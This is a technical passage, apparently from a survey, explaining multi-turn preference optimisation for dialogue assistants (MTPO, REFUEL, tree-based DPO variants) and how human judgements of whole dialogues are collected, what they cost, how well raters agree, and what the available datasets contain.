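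This means finding the rival that does best against each policy, then choosing the policy whose worst result is highest. A policy wins exactly half of its comparisons with a copy of itself, so no policy can guarantee winning more than half. By the minimax theorem of game theory, some policy does guarantee half, so no rival beats it more than half the time. If two players both use this policy, neither can gain by switching, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

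*RSPO* (2025) describes the same target for single responses and notes that most existing self-play methods aim for it. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) extends the game to more than two players. These players could represent several groups of annotators or earlier versions of the model.

A target of this kind can handle preferences that no single score can represent. Suppose the assistant can hold three styles of sightseeing dialogue, and three raters rank them as follows:

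| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Brief | Detailed | Friendly |
| Rater 2 | Detailed | Friendly | Brief |
| Rater 3 | Friendly | Brief | Detailed |

Each rater is consistent, but two of the three prefer brief to detailed, two prefer detailed to friendly, and two prefer friendly to brief. No reward model can match all three majorities, because it would have to score brief above detailed, detailed above friendly, and friendly above brief. If its training data contain each pair equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three styles the same score.

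The fit changes with the data. Suppose the model that wrote the training dialogues was brief 60% of the time, detailed 30% and friendly 10%. The best fit scores friendly dialogues 0.07 above brief ones and detailed dialogues 0.48 below brief ones. A policy that maximises this score without a penalty holds only friendly dialogues. It loses two thirds of its comparisons with detailed dialogues, even though the reward model ranks those last. The equilibrium policy uses each style a third of the time and wins exactly half of its comparisons with any rival.

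Picking a style at random isn't obviously better for users, though. Each rater gets their favourite style only a third of the time, while an assistant that found out which style each user liked could please all three. It is also unclear how common such cycles are. Wu, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*, cite older research suggesting that averaged human preferences are often cyclic, but neither they nor Shani and colleagues test whether this holds for people's preferences between dialogues.

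### The value of a reply without a reward

As in other preference training, MTPO penalises both players for departing from the reference model:

$$P_\beta(\pi\succ\pi') = P(\pi\succ\pi') - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The divergences are between distributions over whole dialogues. The user's probabilities cancel, so each divergence is the sum of the divergences at the assistant's turns, averaged over the dialogues the policy holds. Shani and colleagues prove that the game with this penalty has exactly one equilibrium.

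To train individual replies, they define a Q-value based on preferences:

$$Q^{\pi,\pi'}(s_h,y_h)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,P(\tau\succ\pi')-\beta\sum_{j=h}^{H}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_j)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_j)\big)\;\middle|\;s_h,\,y_h,\ \text{then }\pi\right]$$

This is the chance that the finished dialogue τ beats a dialogue held by the opponent π′, minus the remaining penalties. The value of a reply therefore depends on the opponent.

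The policy continues from the history *s_h*, but its opponent starts again from the opening message. Shani and colleagues admit that this looks odd, but they argue that a good policy should beat every alternative dialogue, including those that would never have reached this history.

The sightseeing request shows why the opponent starts from the opening message. Suppose the current policy asks for the city half the time and guesses Rome half the time, and dialogues that begin with the question beat those that begin with the guess 80% of the time. If the opponent also started from the history after the wrong guess, both players would be recovering from the same mistake, and each would win half the time. The same would be true after the question, so every history would be worth 0.5, and the algorithm couldn't use the values of later histories to learn which opening reply was better. When the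 opponent starts from the opening message, the history after the question is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65, and the one after the guess is worth 0.35.

### How MTPO updates the policy

In each round *t*, MTPO uses the current policy as its own opponent and updates every reply to every history:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid s)^{\beta\eta_t}\;\pi_t(y\mid s)^{1-\beta\eta_t}\;e^{\,\eta_t Q^{\pi_t,\pi_t}(s,y)}$$

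The first two factors blend the current policy with the reference model, which pulls the policy slightly back toward the reference model in every round. The last factor makes replies with high Q-values more probable, and η_t sets the step size.

In the example, suppose the reference model also asks half the time, later replies carry no penalty, and η is 1. The odds of asking rise by a factor of *e*^(0.65 − 0.35) = 1.35, so the new policy asks 57% of the time. Its opponent in the next round also asks 57% of the time, which makes that opponent harder to beat. With β = 0.1, repeated updates settle at asking 95% of the time, where the penalty for departing from the reference model balances the advantage of asking.

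For the step size η_t = 2/(β(*t* + 2)), Shani and colleagues prove that the policy approaches the equilibrium π*_β:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\,\|\,\pi_t)\;\le\;\frac{32\,H\,Q_{\max}^2}{\beta^2\,(t+1)}$$

*Q*_max bounds the size of the Q-values. The result covers the latest policy, not just an average over all rounds, and it doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model. Preferences only have to be symmetric, meaning that *P*(τ ≻ τ′) and *P*(τ′ ≻ τ) add up to 1. But the proof assumes exact Q-values, a fixed number of turns, and a policy that can set the probability of each reply to each history separately. It also assumes that the user's behaviour and the preferences stay the same throughout.

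The bound is too loose to predict how long real training will take. The experiments used dialogues of about ten turns, 50,000 training steps and a β of 0.01 or less. Even if every step were an exact update and *Q*_max were only 1, the bound would be 64 at β = 0.01. With a divergence that large, a typical dialogue from the equilibrium policy could be *e*⁶⁴ times as likely under that policy as under the trained one.

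### What the practical version leaves out

Nobody can list every history of a real conversation, so the version for language models estimates the Q-values from samples. The current policy holds two dialogues from each opening, and the preference model estimates how likely each is to beat the other. A separate network, the value network or critic, reads a history and predicts *V*, the average Q-value of the replies the policy might give there. The difference *Q* − *V* is the advantage, *A*, and training minimises

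$$-\hat A(s,y)\,\log\pi(y\mid s)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

A reply becomes more probable if the dialogue went better than the critic predicted from the preceding history, and less probable if it went worse. Subtracting *V* lets the algorithm learn from two dialogues whose histories have nothing in common after the opening. Like the offset in DPO, *V* depends only on the history, but here a network has to estimate it.

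The practical version also drops the part of the update that keeps the new policy close to the previous one. Shani and colleagues argue that the penalty for moving away from the reference model already keeps training stable, though they expect restoring the dropped part would help.

MTPO uses a preference model that is trained in advance on stored comparisons and not updated later. Its comparisons are called "adaptive", in contrast to a fixed reward model, but only the opponent adapts. If the policy learns to hold dialogues unlike the stored ones, the preference model may compare them incorrectly, just as a reward model might score them incorrectly.

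In a variant called MTPO-τ, both players use a blend of the current policy and the reference model. The variant leads to the same equilibrium and did somewhat better in the paper's tests with AI judges. Shani and colleagues suspect that the blend makes the dialogues more varied. When a policy nearly always gives the same replies, its two dialogues are so similar that it learns little from comparing them.

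The algorithm also works with a reward model. Replacing *P*(τ ≻ π′) with the reward of the finished dialogue gives what the paper calls multi-turn RLHF, which converges to the best penalised policy for that reward. Both this method and MTPO judge whole dialogues, so comparing them tests the effect of the preference model and the moving opponent.

Wu and colleagues extended the approach by collecting a preference after every turn and adding up the results. In their "optimistic" version, each update counts the results against the latest opponent twice and subtracts those against the one before, to account for how the opponent is likely to change next. This version needs a number of updates proportional to 1/ε to come within ε of the equilibrium, whereas by their account earlier methods, including MTPO, need a number proportional to 1/ε². Collecting preferences at every turn also shows more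 precisely where a dialogue went wrong. However, raters then have to judge the clarifying question before the user has answered it, which Shani and colleagues wanted to avoid. A dialogue rated worse at that turn can still come out ahead in the total if it does better at later turns.

### REFUEL: finishing the same dialogue twice

Gao and colleagues wanted to avoid the value network, which takes up a lot of memory when both it and the policy have billions of parameters. REFUEL replaces it with a second attempt from the same history. One training example takes four steps:

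1. The algorithm draws an opening message from a dataset, a dialogue length *H* of one to five turns, and a turn *h* within that length.
2. The current policy π_t talks with the simulated user for *H* turns. Its reply at turn *h* is *y*.
3. The algorithm goes back to the history just before *y*. The policy writes another reply, *y*′, and continues from there to turn *H*.
4. A reward model scores both complete dialogues, τ and τ′.

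To turn the scores into an update, REFUEL starts from a penalised problem like the one behind DPO. The new policy should choose replies with high Q-values without moving far from π_t, the policy that held the dialogues. The solution is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid s_h)=\frac{\pi_t(y\mid s_h)\,e^{\,\eta Q^{\pi_t}(s_h,y)}}{Z(s_h)}$$

Here η sets how far the policy may move. As in DPO, solving for the Q-value gives a log-ratio plus an offset, log *Z*(*s_h*), both divided by η. The offset is the same for *y* and *y*′ because both answer the history *s_h*, so it cancels when one Q-value is subtracted from the other:

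$$Q^{\pi_t}(s_h,y)-Q^{\pi_t}(s_h,y')=\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y\mid s_h)}{\pi_t(y\mid s_h)}-\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y'\mid s_h)}{\pi_t(y'\mid s_h)}\right)$$

The Q-values are unknown, but the score of a finished dialogue equals the Q-value of its reply on average. REFUEL therefore fits the difference of log-ratios to the difference of scores by least squares:

$$L(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid s_h)}{\pi_t(y\mid s_h)}-\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid s_h)}{\pi_t(y'\mid s_h)}\right)-\big(r(\tau)-r(\tau')\big)\right]^2$$

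where the expectation is over the squared error for each pair.

Least squares matters because the prediction that minimizes average squared error is the mean. In the earlier example of a reliable reply worth 1 and a risky one worth 1.2 on average, the risky reply scores 11 points more in a tenth of the pairs and 1 point less in the rest. REFUEL fits the average difference of 0.2, so it ranks the replies correctly, unlike multi-turn DPO.

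Estimating the average accurately can take many samples, however. In this extreme case, the differences have a standard deviation of 3.6, so estimating their average of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 1,300 pairs. REFUEL rarely sees the same history twice and depends on the network to generalise across similar ones.

### One update with numbers

Suppose the policy asks for the city 20% of the time and guesses Rome 80% of the time, and η is 0.25. In one pair of sightseeing dialogues, asking leads to a score of 9 and guessing to a score of 5. The policy hasn't changed yet, so both log-ratios are zero, and the squared error is (0 − 4)² = 16. The error would be zero if the log-ratio for asking exceeded the one for guessing by 0.25 × 4 = 1. The odds of asking would then rise by a factor of *e*, from 0.25 to 0.68, and the policy would ask 40% of the time.

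But in this pair the assistant happened to use the answer properly. As before, asking scores only 4 when it doesn't. If it uses the answer properly half the time, asking scores 6.5 on average, against 5.4 for guessing. Over many pairs, the target is therefore 0.25 × (6.5 − 5.4) = 0.275, and asking becomes only slightly more common, at 25%.

Other pairs branch at the second turn, where the assistant already knows about Lisbon and the stairs. From these, it learns to use that information. If it does so 80% of the time in the next round, asking is worth 8 points. Repeating the calculation with the new dialogues then raises the chance of asking to 39%. With the old dialogues, the value of asking would have stayed at 6.5, so REFUEL generates new ones after each round.

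### What REFUEL guarantees

Gao and colleagues compare the trained policies with any other policy π*. They prove that at least one of the policies from *T* rounds of training comes close to π* in average reward. Its shortfall is at most a constant multiple of

$$\frac{H}{\sqrt{T}}+H\sqrt{\varepsilon\,C_y\,C_s}$$

The first term shrinks with more rounds. In the second term, ε is the average squared error in predicting the difference between two Q-values. *C_s* is the largest ratio between how often π* reaches a history and how often any of the trained policies reaches it, and *C_y* is the corresponding ratio for replies.

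The theorem's coverage condition requires both ratios to be finite. If π* asks for the city 90% of the time and one of the trained policies asks only 1% of the time, *C_y* is at least 90, and the error term grows by a factor of about 9.5. If that policy never asks, *C_y* is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. No training dialogue from that round would show what happens after the question. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that REFUEL can't deliberately search for strategies its policy doesn't already try.

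For real text, these ratios can be very large. If π* makes each token of some 100-token reply 10% more probable than the current policy does, *C_y* is already about 14,000. The proof also starts from a uniformly random policy, while the main experiment started from a trained chat model and ran for only two rounds. The theorem gives a reason to expect the method to improve with good coverage and accurate predictions, but little basis for predicting how good the resulting model will be.

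Another theoretical result supports predicting differences. Gao and colleagues prove that a model able to predict the Q-values can always predict their differences at least as well, and they show by example that the reverse isn't true. Suppose two replies are both worth 1, and a very simple model can only assign them opposite values, such as +1 and −1. The model can't represent both values, but it can represent their difference, which is zero.

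### The shared history returns

The reward model in REFUEL judges whole dialogues, but the update compares two replies to the same history. This is the same as the same-instruction case, except that each reply's score also covers the turns that followed it.

MTPO keeps only the shared opening and has to estimate the value of each later history with a critic. But it needs no reward model and can learn from cyclic preferences, which REFUEL's numerical scores can't represent. Human raters couldn't directly replace REFUEL's reward model, because a choice between two dialogues doesn't measure how many points better one of them was. Raters could provide the comparisons used to train a reward model, but REFUEL uses an existing one.

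Wu and colleagues' practical algorithm combines a preference model with restarts. At each turn of a dialogue, the policy writes several replies to the same history and finishes each conversation, and the preference model compares them turn by turn. Because the conversations all start from the same history, they win half of their comparisons on average. Instead of estimating log *Z*, the algorithm can therefore use a constant based on half a win for each remaining turn. The constant is exact when all replies tie and a good approximation when the steps are small. In their conversation experiment, however, they saved time by comparing only the immediate replies. This leaves out the later effects that restarting is meant to capture, though they report that using the full conversations made little difference.

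### Branching at every turn

More recent methods restart dialogues at many points and train on the results with ordinary DPO. Baruch, Butman and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tree Optimization*, train an assistant for motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change a habit. GPT-3.5 plays patients who smoke or have obesity, with 96 profiles that vary in age, gender, cooperation and other details. At every turn, the method goes through the following cycle:

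1. The assistant writes *N* possible replies to the current history.
2. Each reply starts a branch, which the simulated patient and the assistant continue for *K* more messages.
3. GPT-3.5, in a separate role, fills in two questionnaires about each branch, and their average is the score.
4. The best and worst replies become a DPO pair if their scores differ by at least 0.1.
5. The conversation continues from the best reply, and the patient answers it afresh.

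After collecting dialogues from many patients, the researchers updated the assistant with DPO and repeated the process. They ran seven rounds with *K* = 0, where the evaluator sees no further messages, and seven with *K* = 5.

The offset cancels because both replies in a pair share a history. But DPO ignores the size of the difference between their scores, so a risky reply that is better on average can still lose most of its comparisons. As in segment-level DPO, choosing among several branches also increases the effect of luck. The threshold of 0.1 removes near-ties but doesn't reduce this effect.

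The histories are slightly unrealistic too. During training, each conversation continues from the best of *N* replies, but the finished assistant has no evaluator to choose its replies. Training may therefore include too few conversations that have gone badly. REFUEL avoids this by continuing from whatever reply its policy gives.

Stopping after five messages saves time and leaves out chance events later in the conversation. But the evaluator then judges an unfinished session, so a question whose benefit appears ten messages later may look no better than small talk.

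Long, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization*, deal with luck more directly. Their coach writes several replies at a chosen turn, and the simulated client gives several answers to each one. An AI judge scores every coach reply from 1 to 5 on three aspects of coaching. Then, for each aspect, the method adds the average value of what follows to the reply's own score:

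$$Q(\text{reply})=r(\text{reply})+\gamma\cdot\text{average }Q\text{ over the continuations}$$

The formula applies one discount γ per message, so a coach reply two messages later is weighted by γ². With γ = 0.9, an open question that scores 3 and leads to coach replies averaging 4.5 has a value of 3 + 0.81 × 4.5 = 6.6. Direct advice that scores 4 but leads to replies averaging 3 has a value of 6.4. Averaging over the client's possible answers before choosing a winner reduces the effect of a single lucky answer.

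A pair enters DPO training only if the winner is at least as good on all three aspects and better on at least one. It is unclear whether the offset always cancels. The loss uses one shared history for both replies, but the paper also describes comparing replies at the same level of the tree, and these can follow different client answers.

Long and colleagues also train the simulated client, with the preferences reversed, so that it learns to give answers the coach handles badly. This gives the coach practice with difficult conversations, but the averages then reflect an increasingly difficult client, who may not resemble the people the coach will meet.

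### The cost in dialogues and models

Full trees grow quickly. With two coach replies and two client answers at each step, three levels contain 2 + 8 + 32 = 42 coach replies. *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (2026) notes that this growth also makes training concentrate on the later stages of a dialogue, where most of the branches are. It therefore limits how far ahead the tree extends and continues from a single node chosen at random. *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (2026) uses a scorer to add branches to promising partial runs and stop unpromising ones early. If the scorer undervalued clarifying questions, it could stop branches containing them before their benefit appeared.

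The following table shows what each method requires for a dialogue with ten assistant turns. The figures are based on five competing replies for the method from Wu and colleagues, and two replies with *K* = 5 for Preference Tree Optimization. REFUEL's figures are averages over the possible restart turns.

| Method | Assistant replies | Simulated user messages | Comparisons for training | Models besides the policy and the simulated user |
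|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTPO | 20 | 18 | One, between two whole dialogues | Reference model, value network, preference model |
| REFUEL | 15.5 | 13.5 | One, between two replies | Copy of the policy from the start of the round, reward model |
| Wu and colleagues, full version | 230 | 189 | Ten groups of five replies | Copy of the policy from the start of the round, preference model |
| Preference Tree Optimization | 60 | 70 | Up to ten pairs of replies | Reference model for DPO, evaluator |

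The number of replies alone doesn't show which method is most efficient. From one comparison, MTPO trains the model on all 20 replies, with the critic dividing the credit among them, while REFUEL trains it on only the two replies where the dialogues split. Preference Tree Optimization gets more pairs from each dialogue, but it stops most branches early and needs an evaluator call for each branch.

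In its main experiment, REFUEL used about 64,000 pairs per round from dialogues of up to five turns. Each pair contained an average of five assistant replies, so each round involved about 320,000 replies, plus about 190,000 messages from a simulated user with 70 billion parameters. The policy had only 8 billion parameters, so the simulated user may well have accounted for much of the computation.

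## Collecting human judgements of whole dialogues

The preference model in MTPO and the reward model in REFUEL both take the place of a person who has read two finished dialogues. To use real human judgements instead, developers need two complete dialogues, a stated question about them, a rule for what the dialogues must have in common, and a rater able to read both.

What the two compared dialogues have in common determines which algorithms can use the preference label. Multi-turn DPO and MTPO require both dialogues to start from the same opening message. A separate reward model can also learn from two dialogues with nothing in common, but the label then partly reflects which user had the easier request.

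People's judgements also depend on the question they are asked. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) asked people to compare two assistants after a conversation. Only 10% called it a tie when asked which assistant was better overall, but 65% did when asked about trust, ethics and safety. Most ordinary conversations probably contain nothing that would help a user answer the second question.

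### Who judges, and at what point

Researchers who evaluate chatbots have used four main designs:

| Design | What the rater does | What the rater doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| Choice at every turn | Talks with the assistant and picks one of two replies each time | Where the rejected reply would have led |
| Choice between finished dialogues | Reads two transcripts and picks the better assistant | Anything the users wanted but didn't write |
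| Rating by the user | Talks with one assistant and scores it | How another assistant would have done |
| Rating by an outside reader | Reads one transcript and scores it | The user's unwritten wishes, and any alternative |

When raters choose between replies at every turn, their labels compare replies to the same instruction. *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025) offers some evidence of what such raters miss. The researchers ranked pairs of replies by searching through possible continuations of the dialogue, then asked two people to judge 160 pairs for each of two tasks, emotional support and persuading someone to donate. When the judges disagreed with the search, they had often called the pair a tie. The researchers suggest that the judges couldn't foresee how the conversation would develop. This fits the argument for judging whole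 dialogues, but the replies may also have been equally good, and the search may have favoured one by chance.

Scores for single dialogues can be turned into preferences by comparing them, but one person's 4 may be another's 3. Having the same person talk with both assistants and choose between them avoids this problem. *HAL* (2026), a study of how humanlike chatbots seem, had people exchange at least two turns with each of two models and then say which seemed more human, giving 326 usable comparisons. This method works less well for practical requests, because the first conversation affects the second. Someone who has planned a trip to Lisbon with one assistant already knows what to tell the next one.

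### Comparing dialogues that share nothing

The best-known method for comparing finished dialogues is *ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019). A reader sees two conversations side by side, each between a chatbot and a person, usually a different person in each. The people's messages appear in grey, and the reader judges only the chatbots, answering questions such as "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?"

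The researchers tested 13 wordings to choose their questions. For each task, they picked one pair of dialogues in which a human speaker was clearly better than a weak, repetitive chatbot. About 20 people answered each question. For questions about how interesting the speakers were, the share who gave the most common answer ranged from 69.6% to 86.7%. The best wording had readers suppose that one speaker was interesting and the other boring.

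These shares look higher than the agreement rates from single-turn work because they measure how many readers gave the same answer, not how often two readers agreed. If 86.7% of readers give the same answer, two readers picked at random agree about 77% of the time, and at 69.6% they agree only 58% of the time. InstructGPT's labelers agreed 73% of the time, on pairs that were not selected for being easy. With so few readers and only one pair of dialogues, the gap between the best and worst wordings could be due to chance.

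The method worked well for ranking systems. Li, Weston and Roller compared seven chatbots and human speakers in all 28 pairings, and found no cyclic preferences of the kind that motivate MTPO. However, this finding concerns average results for whole systems, and cycles could still exist between styles of dialogue. On a second set of chatbots, readers' choices showed a statistically significant difference in engagingness for eight of ten pairings, while users' numerical ratings showed one for six.

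Because conversations with people are expensive to collect, the researchers also had each chatbot talk to itself. Readers ranked the chatbots in almost the same order from these "self-chats" as from the human conversations, except that one model fell from fifth of eight to last. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) uses self-chats for some routine design choices and human conversations for the final evaluation, which is a sensible compromise.

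### What each design detects

Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) compared the designs directly in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*. Crowdworkers played a character described in two sentences and exchanged six messages each way with a chatbot. The researchers compared BlenderBot, which had 2.7 billion parameters, with three alternatives they expected to be worse. The table shows how often BlenderBot won on the question of which partner people would prefer.

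| BlenderBot compared with | Choice at every turn | Choice between finished dialogues | User's rating of each turn | User's final rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same model without a minimum reply length | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| A version with 90 million parameters | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| A model not fine-tuned on dialogue | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

The third column uses human conversations, not self-chats. The per-turn columns leave out the first turns and count which model won most turns in each conversation, which usually makes the differences look larger. The 93%, for example, comes from a model that won 82% of individual turns.

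No design was best for all three pairs. Side-by-side comparison made differences in length obvious, especially over a whole dialogue. The model without dialogue training often gave replies that made little sense in context. People talking with the model noticed this at once, but people who only read the conversations were much less sensitive to it. When raters judged which speaker sounded more human, BlenderBot won 93% of conversations judged turn by turn but only 54% of comparisons between finished transcripts.

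This is a serious weakness for training data. If readers miss replies that ignore the user, their labels won't discourage such replies. The models in this study are far weaker than current ones, though, and current assistants may more often differ in subtle ways that build up over several turns. The study provides only weak evidence that whole-dialogue comparison detects such differences better. The 56% in the second row is close to chance, and reliably detecting a true win rate of 56% would take about 540 verdicts, while the study collected an average of 324 per comparison.

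Whole-dialogue judgements may also depend too much on how the conversation ends. Smith and colleagues found that users' ratings of later turns predicted their final rating better than their ratings of earlier turns did. They suspect a recency bias. If they are right, raters would give an early clarifying question too little credit, even after seeing its benefit. The finding also casts doubt on the assumption behind DMPO's discount, that the judge gives later turns less weight.

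### How well readers agree

How much people agree when judging whole dialogues depends greatly on the question they are asked. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. For *ConvoDrift* (2026), three people checked labels for whether a conversation's tone had drifted and in which direction. On the 175 conversations that all three read, alpha was 0.76 for drift and 0.78 for direction.

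Broader questions can produce much less agreement. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), three outside readers rated 314 dialogues of about 20 messages each on preference and style. Alpha was below 0.25 for every question. The researchers attribute the low agreement to personal taste and to the length of the dialogues, because readers could reach different verdicts by focusing on different messages. More careful instructions might reduce the disagreement caused by length, but not the disagreement caused by taste.

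*Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple LLM Judges* (2025) reports moderate agreement among five people who rated the overall quality of conversations between students and chatbots. All five agreed on 45% of dialogues, four on 25%, and three on the remaining 30%. Two raters picked at random would therefore agree about 70% of the time. This is close to the figure for InstructGPT, though these raters judged single dialogues rather than choosing between two.

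Low agreement between raters can reflect different preferences as well as carelessness. Petrova and colleagues ranked 28 models and found that a model's rank within one age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average. One model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Training on data that merges such groups into one preference treats real differences between people as noise.

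### What a label costs

Comparing existing transcripts is quick. Smith and colleagues report about six hours of work for an average of 324 choices between finished dialogues, or roughly a minute per choice. A minute is little time to read 24 messages and write a reason, so some readers may have skimmed. A conversation with a choice at every turn took about nine minutes but produced six labels, or about a minute and a half per label.

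New dialogues cost more. In the 2025 study, students received a $10 gift card for every 15 conversations, and raters earned $5 for every ten dialogues they read. At those rates, two new dialogues and one reader for both would cost $2.33. Petrova and colleagues paid £9 an hour for a conversation and five questions that together typically took 15 minutes, which comes to £2.25. Bansal and colleagues, by contrast, paid 36 cents to have a person compare two single responses.

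Developers can lower the cost by using each dialogue in several comparisons. With 100 dialogues from each of two models, they can form 10,000 pairs, but these still contain only 200 different dialogues. Li, Weston and Roller found that results were more consistent across repeated experiments when they used as many different pairs as possible.

Fatigue also limits how much one person can judge. In *MASCOT* (2026), a study of AI companions, 20 people chose which of two conversations was better overall, and each judged only ten cases. With two ratings per case, the study collected 200 choices. Those are enough to compare two systems but far too few to train a reward model.

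### What existing datasets contrast

Most public preference datasets lack the contrast that whole-dialogue training needs, between dialogues that differ over more than one turn. In Anthropic HH, both replies in a pair follow the same history. Alternative replies also share a history in PRISM, a 2024 dataset in which people from many countries talked with a range of models. Users rated several replies to their opening message, the conversation continued from the highest-rated one, and later turns again offered alternatives. *MUSIC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Skywork preference dataset, another widely used collection, contains mostly single-turn pairs, and that its multi-turn pairs differ only in the last turn.

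Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models, comes closer. Each model answers in its own conversation and builds on its own earlier replies, so the assistant's side of the two dialogues can differ at every turn. But the user types each message once, and the site sends it to both models. Petrova and colleagues used the same design for HUMAINE, a public dataset that covers 23,404 people and conversations with a median length of six turns. They argue that if the user's messages could differ, people would be comparing different conversations rather than how well the models handled the same one.

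That makes sense for ranking models, but it removes much of the effect of a clarifying question, which Petrova and colleagues want to exclude and Shani and colleagues want to measure. In the sightseeing example, both assistants would receive the user's answer about Lisbon and the stairs, including the one that guessed Rome and never asked. That assistant would lose some credit for the bad guess, but the dataset couldn't show that a user who received only the Rome plan might not have mentioned the stairs.

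In the transcripts that Li, Weston and Roller compared, users reacted to what each chatbot wrote, but the dialogues usually don't share an opening message, so the labels could only be used properly to train a separate reward model. *InterMT* (2025) has 32,459 human annotations of both individual turns and whole conversations, but its conversations mix text and images, and AI agents helped build them. The field lacks a large public set of text dialogues that start from a shared opening, diverge as real users reply, and include human verdicts.

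### Generating the contrast with a model

Li, Zhang and colleagues consider human comparisons of long conversations too expensive to collect at scale. At Petrova and colleagues' rate, 31,000 of them would cost about £70,000, which a large company could afford but many university groups could not. Their alternative, MUSIC (multi-step instruction contrast), creates pairs in which one dialogue should be worse by construction:

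1. The researchers take a conversation of up to five turns from the Skywork dataset and cut it off after a randomly chosen turn.
2. Gemini 1.5 Pro, playing both the user and the assistant, continues it for up to five more turns. This becomes the preferred dialogue.
3. Gemini also writes a second continuation from the same point. At each turn, it invents a request related to the user's but different from it, then writes a good answer to the invented request.
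4. The researchers delete the invented requests. The remaining dialogue contains fluent replies that don't quite answer what the user asked, and it becomes the rejected one.

The simulated user reacts separately in each continuation, so the user's messages diverge. The procedure produced about 31,000 pairs, which the researchers added to about 73,000 from Skywork. They trained one reward model on the combined data and another on the Skywork pairs alone. Both were based on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model with 9 billion parameters.

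Each reward model was tested by using it to steer three-turn conversations. At every turn, Gemma wrote two, four or eight possible replies and the reward model picked one, while Gemini 1.5 Pro played the user. Gemini then judged the finished conversations in pairs, reading each pair in both orders. It preferred the ones steered by the MUSIC-trained model, and its preference generally grew with the number of replies to choose from. On RewardBench, a set of mostly single-turn comparisons, MUSIC training raised accuracy from 85.7% to 87.2%. Most of the gain came from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 78.6% to 82.5%. Accuracy on ordinary chat fell slightly, from 91.9% to 91.6%.

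Gemini wrote the new training dialogues, simulated the user in the main test and judged the results. If Gemini undervalues something that people want from a conversation, that test would not reveal the problem. RewardBench is a more independent check, but it does not measure multi-turn quality.

Some of the MUSIC-trained reward model's improvement over the baseline might come from having more varied data, whether or not the pairs differ over several turns. Both models trained for 2,500 steps of 64 pairs, so the baseline went through its smaller dataset about 2.2 times and the MUSIC-trained model went through its own about 1.5 times. The researchers recommend fewer than two passes to avoid overfitting. Training a third model on 31,000 synthetic pairs that differ only in the last turn would help to test this explanation.

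MUSIC pairs also don't show delayed effects. Every rejected reply answers the wrong request, so a rater could spot the fault without reading any further. Training on such pairs can teach a reward model to use all the turns, but not to reward a clarifying question.

### How much one verdict reveals

A choice between two dialogues gives at most one bit of information. If each dialogue has ten assistant turns, that is at most one bit for 20 replies. Real labels carry less because raters make mistakes. A rater who picks the better dialogue 73% of the time provides only about 0.16 bits per choice.

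In the earlier example of asking for the city, suppose that asking improves the dialogue but chance events limit its win rate to 64%. Developers would then need about 100 labels for an 80% chance of detecting the benefit at the usual significance level. If raters could compare the two opening replies directly and chose the right one 80% of the time, about 20 labels would be enough. A neural network can learn about many habits from each verdict instead of testing them one at a time, but the same noise affects all of them.

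*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) shows that one label for a whole dialogue isn't always fundamentally worse than a label for every turn. The result assumes that the quality of a dialogue is the sum of a reward for each turn, and that a reward model of the right form exists. A model can then be trained to recover the reward for each turn from many varied examples, even if raters reveal only which dialogue has the higher total.

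Suppose asking for the city adds *a* points and planning a route without stairs adds *b*. If the assistant does either both or neither in every dialogue in the data, the labels can show only that *a* + *b* is positive. For the model to separate the two effects, the data must include some dialogues where the assistant asks and then plans badly, or guesses and then plans well. Good coverage means that the data includes the relevant choices in enough different combinations.

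### What coverage demands of dialogue data

Jia and colleagues measure coverage with the same kind of ratio as REFUEL's guarantee, here between the target policy π and the policy that produced the data. They compare two versions of it:

$$C_{\text{step}}=\max_{h}\,\sup_{s,y}\frac{P_\pi(s_h=s,\,y_h=y)}{P_{\text{data}}(s_h=s,\,y_h=y)}, \qquad C_{\text{dialogue}}=\sup_{\tau}\frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P_{\text{data}}(\tau)}$$

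*C*_step compares the two policies one step at a time, and *C*_dialogue compares them over whole dialogues. For example, suppose a dialogue has ten turns with two possible replies at each, and the data policy picks between them at random while the target policy always picks the better one. If the situation at each turn doesn't depend on earlier replies, *C*_step is only 2. But the data policy produces the target's complete dialogue with probability 1/1,024, so *C*_dialogue is 1,024.

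Earlier analyses of learning from whole-run preferences mostly depended on the second, much larger ratio. Jia and colleagues prove that the first is enough. With *n* preference pairs, and leaving out a term for the number of candidate reward models, the error in predicting how much better one policy's dialogues are than another's is at most a constant times

$$H^{3/2}\,V_{\max}\,e^{2V_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{step}}}{n}}$$

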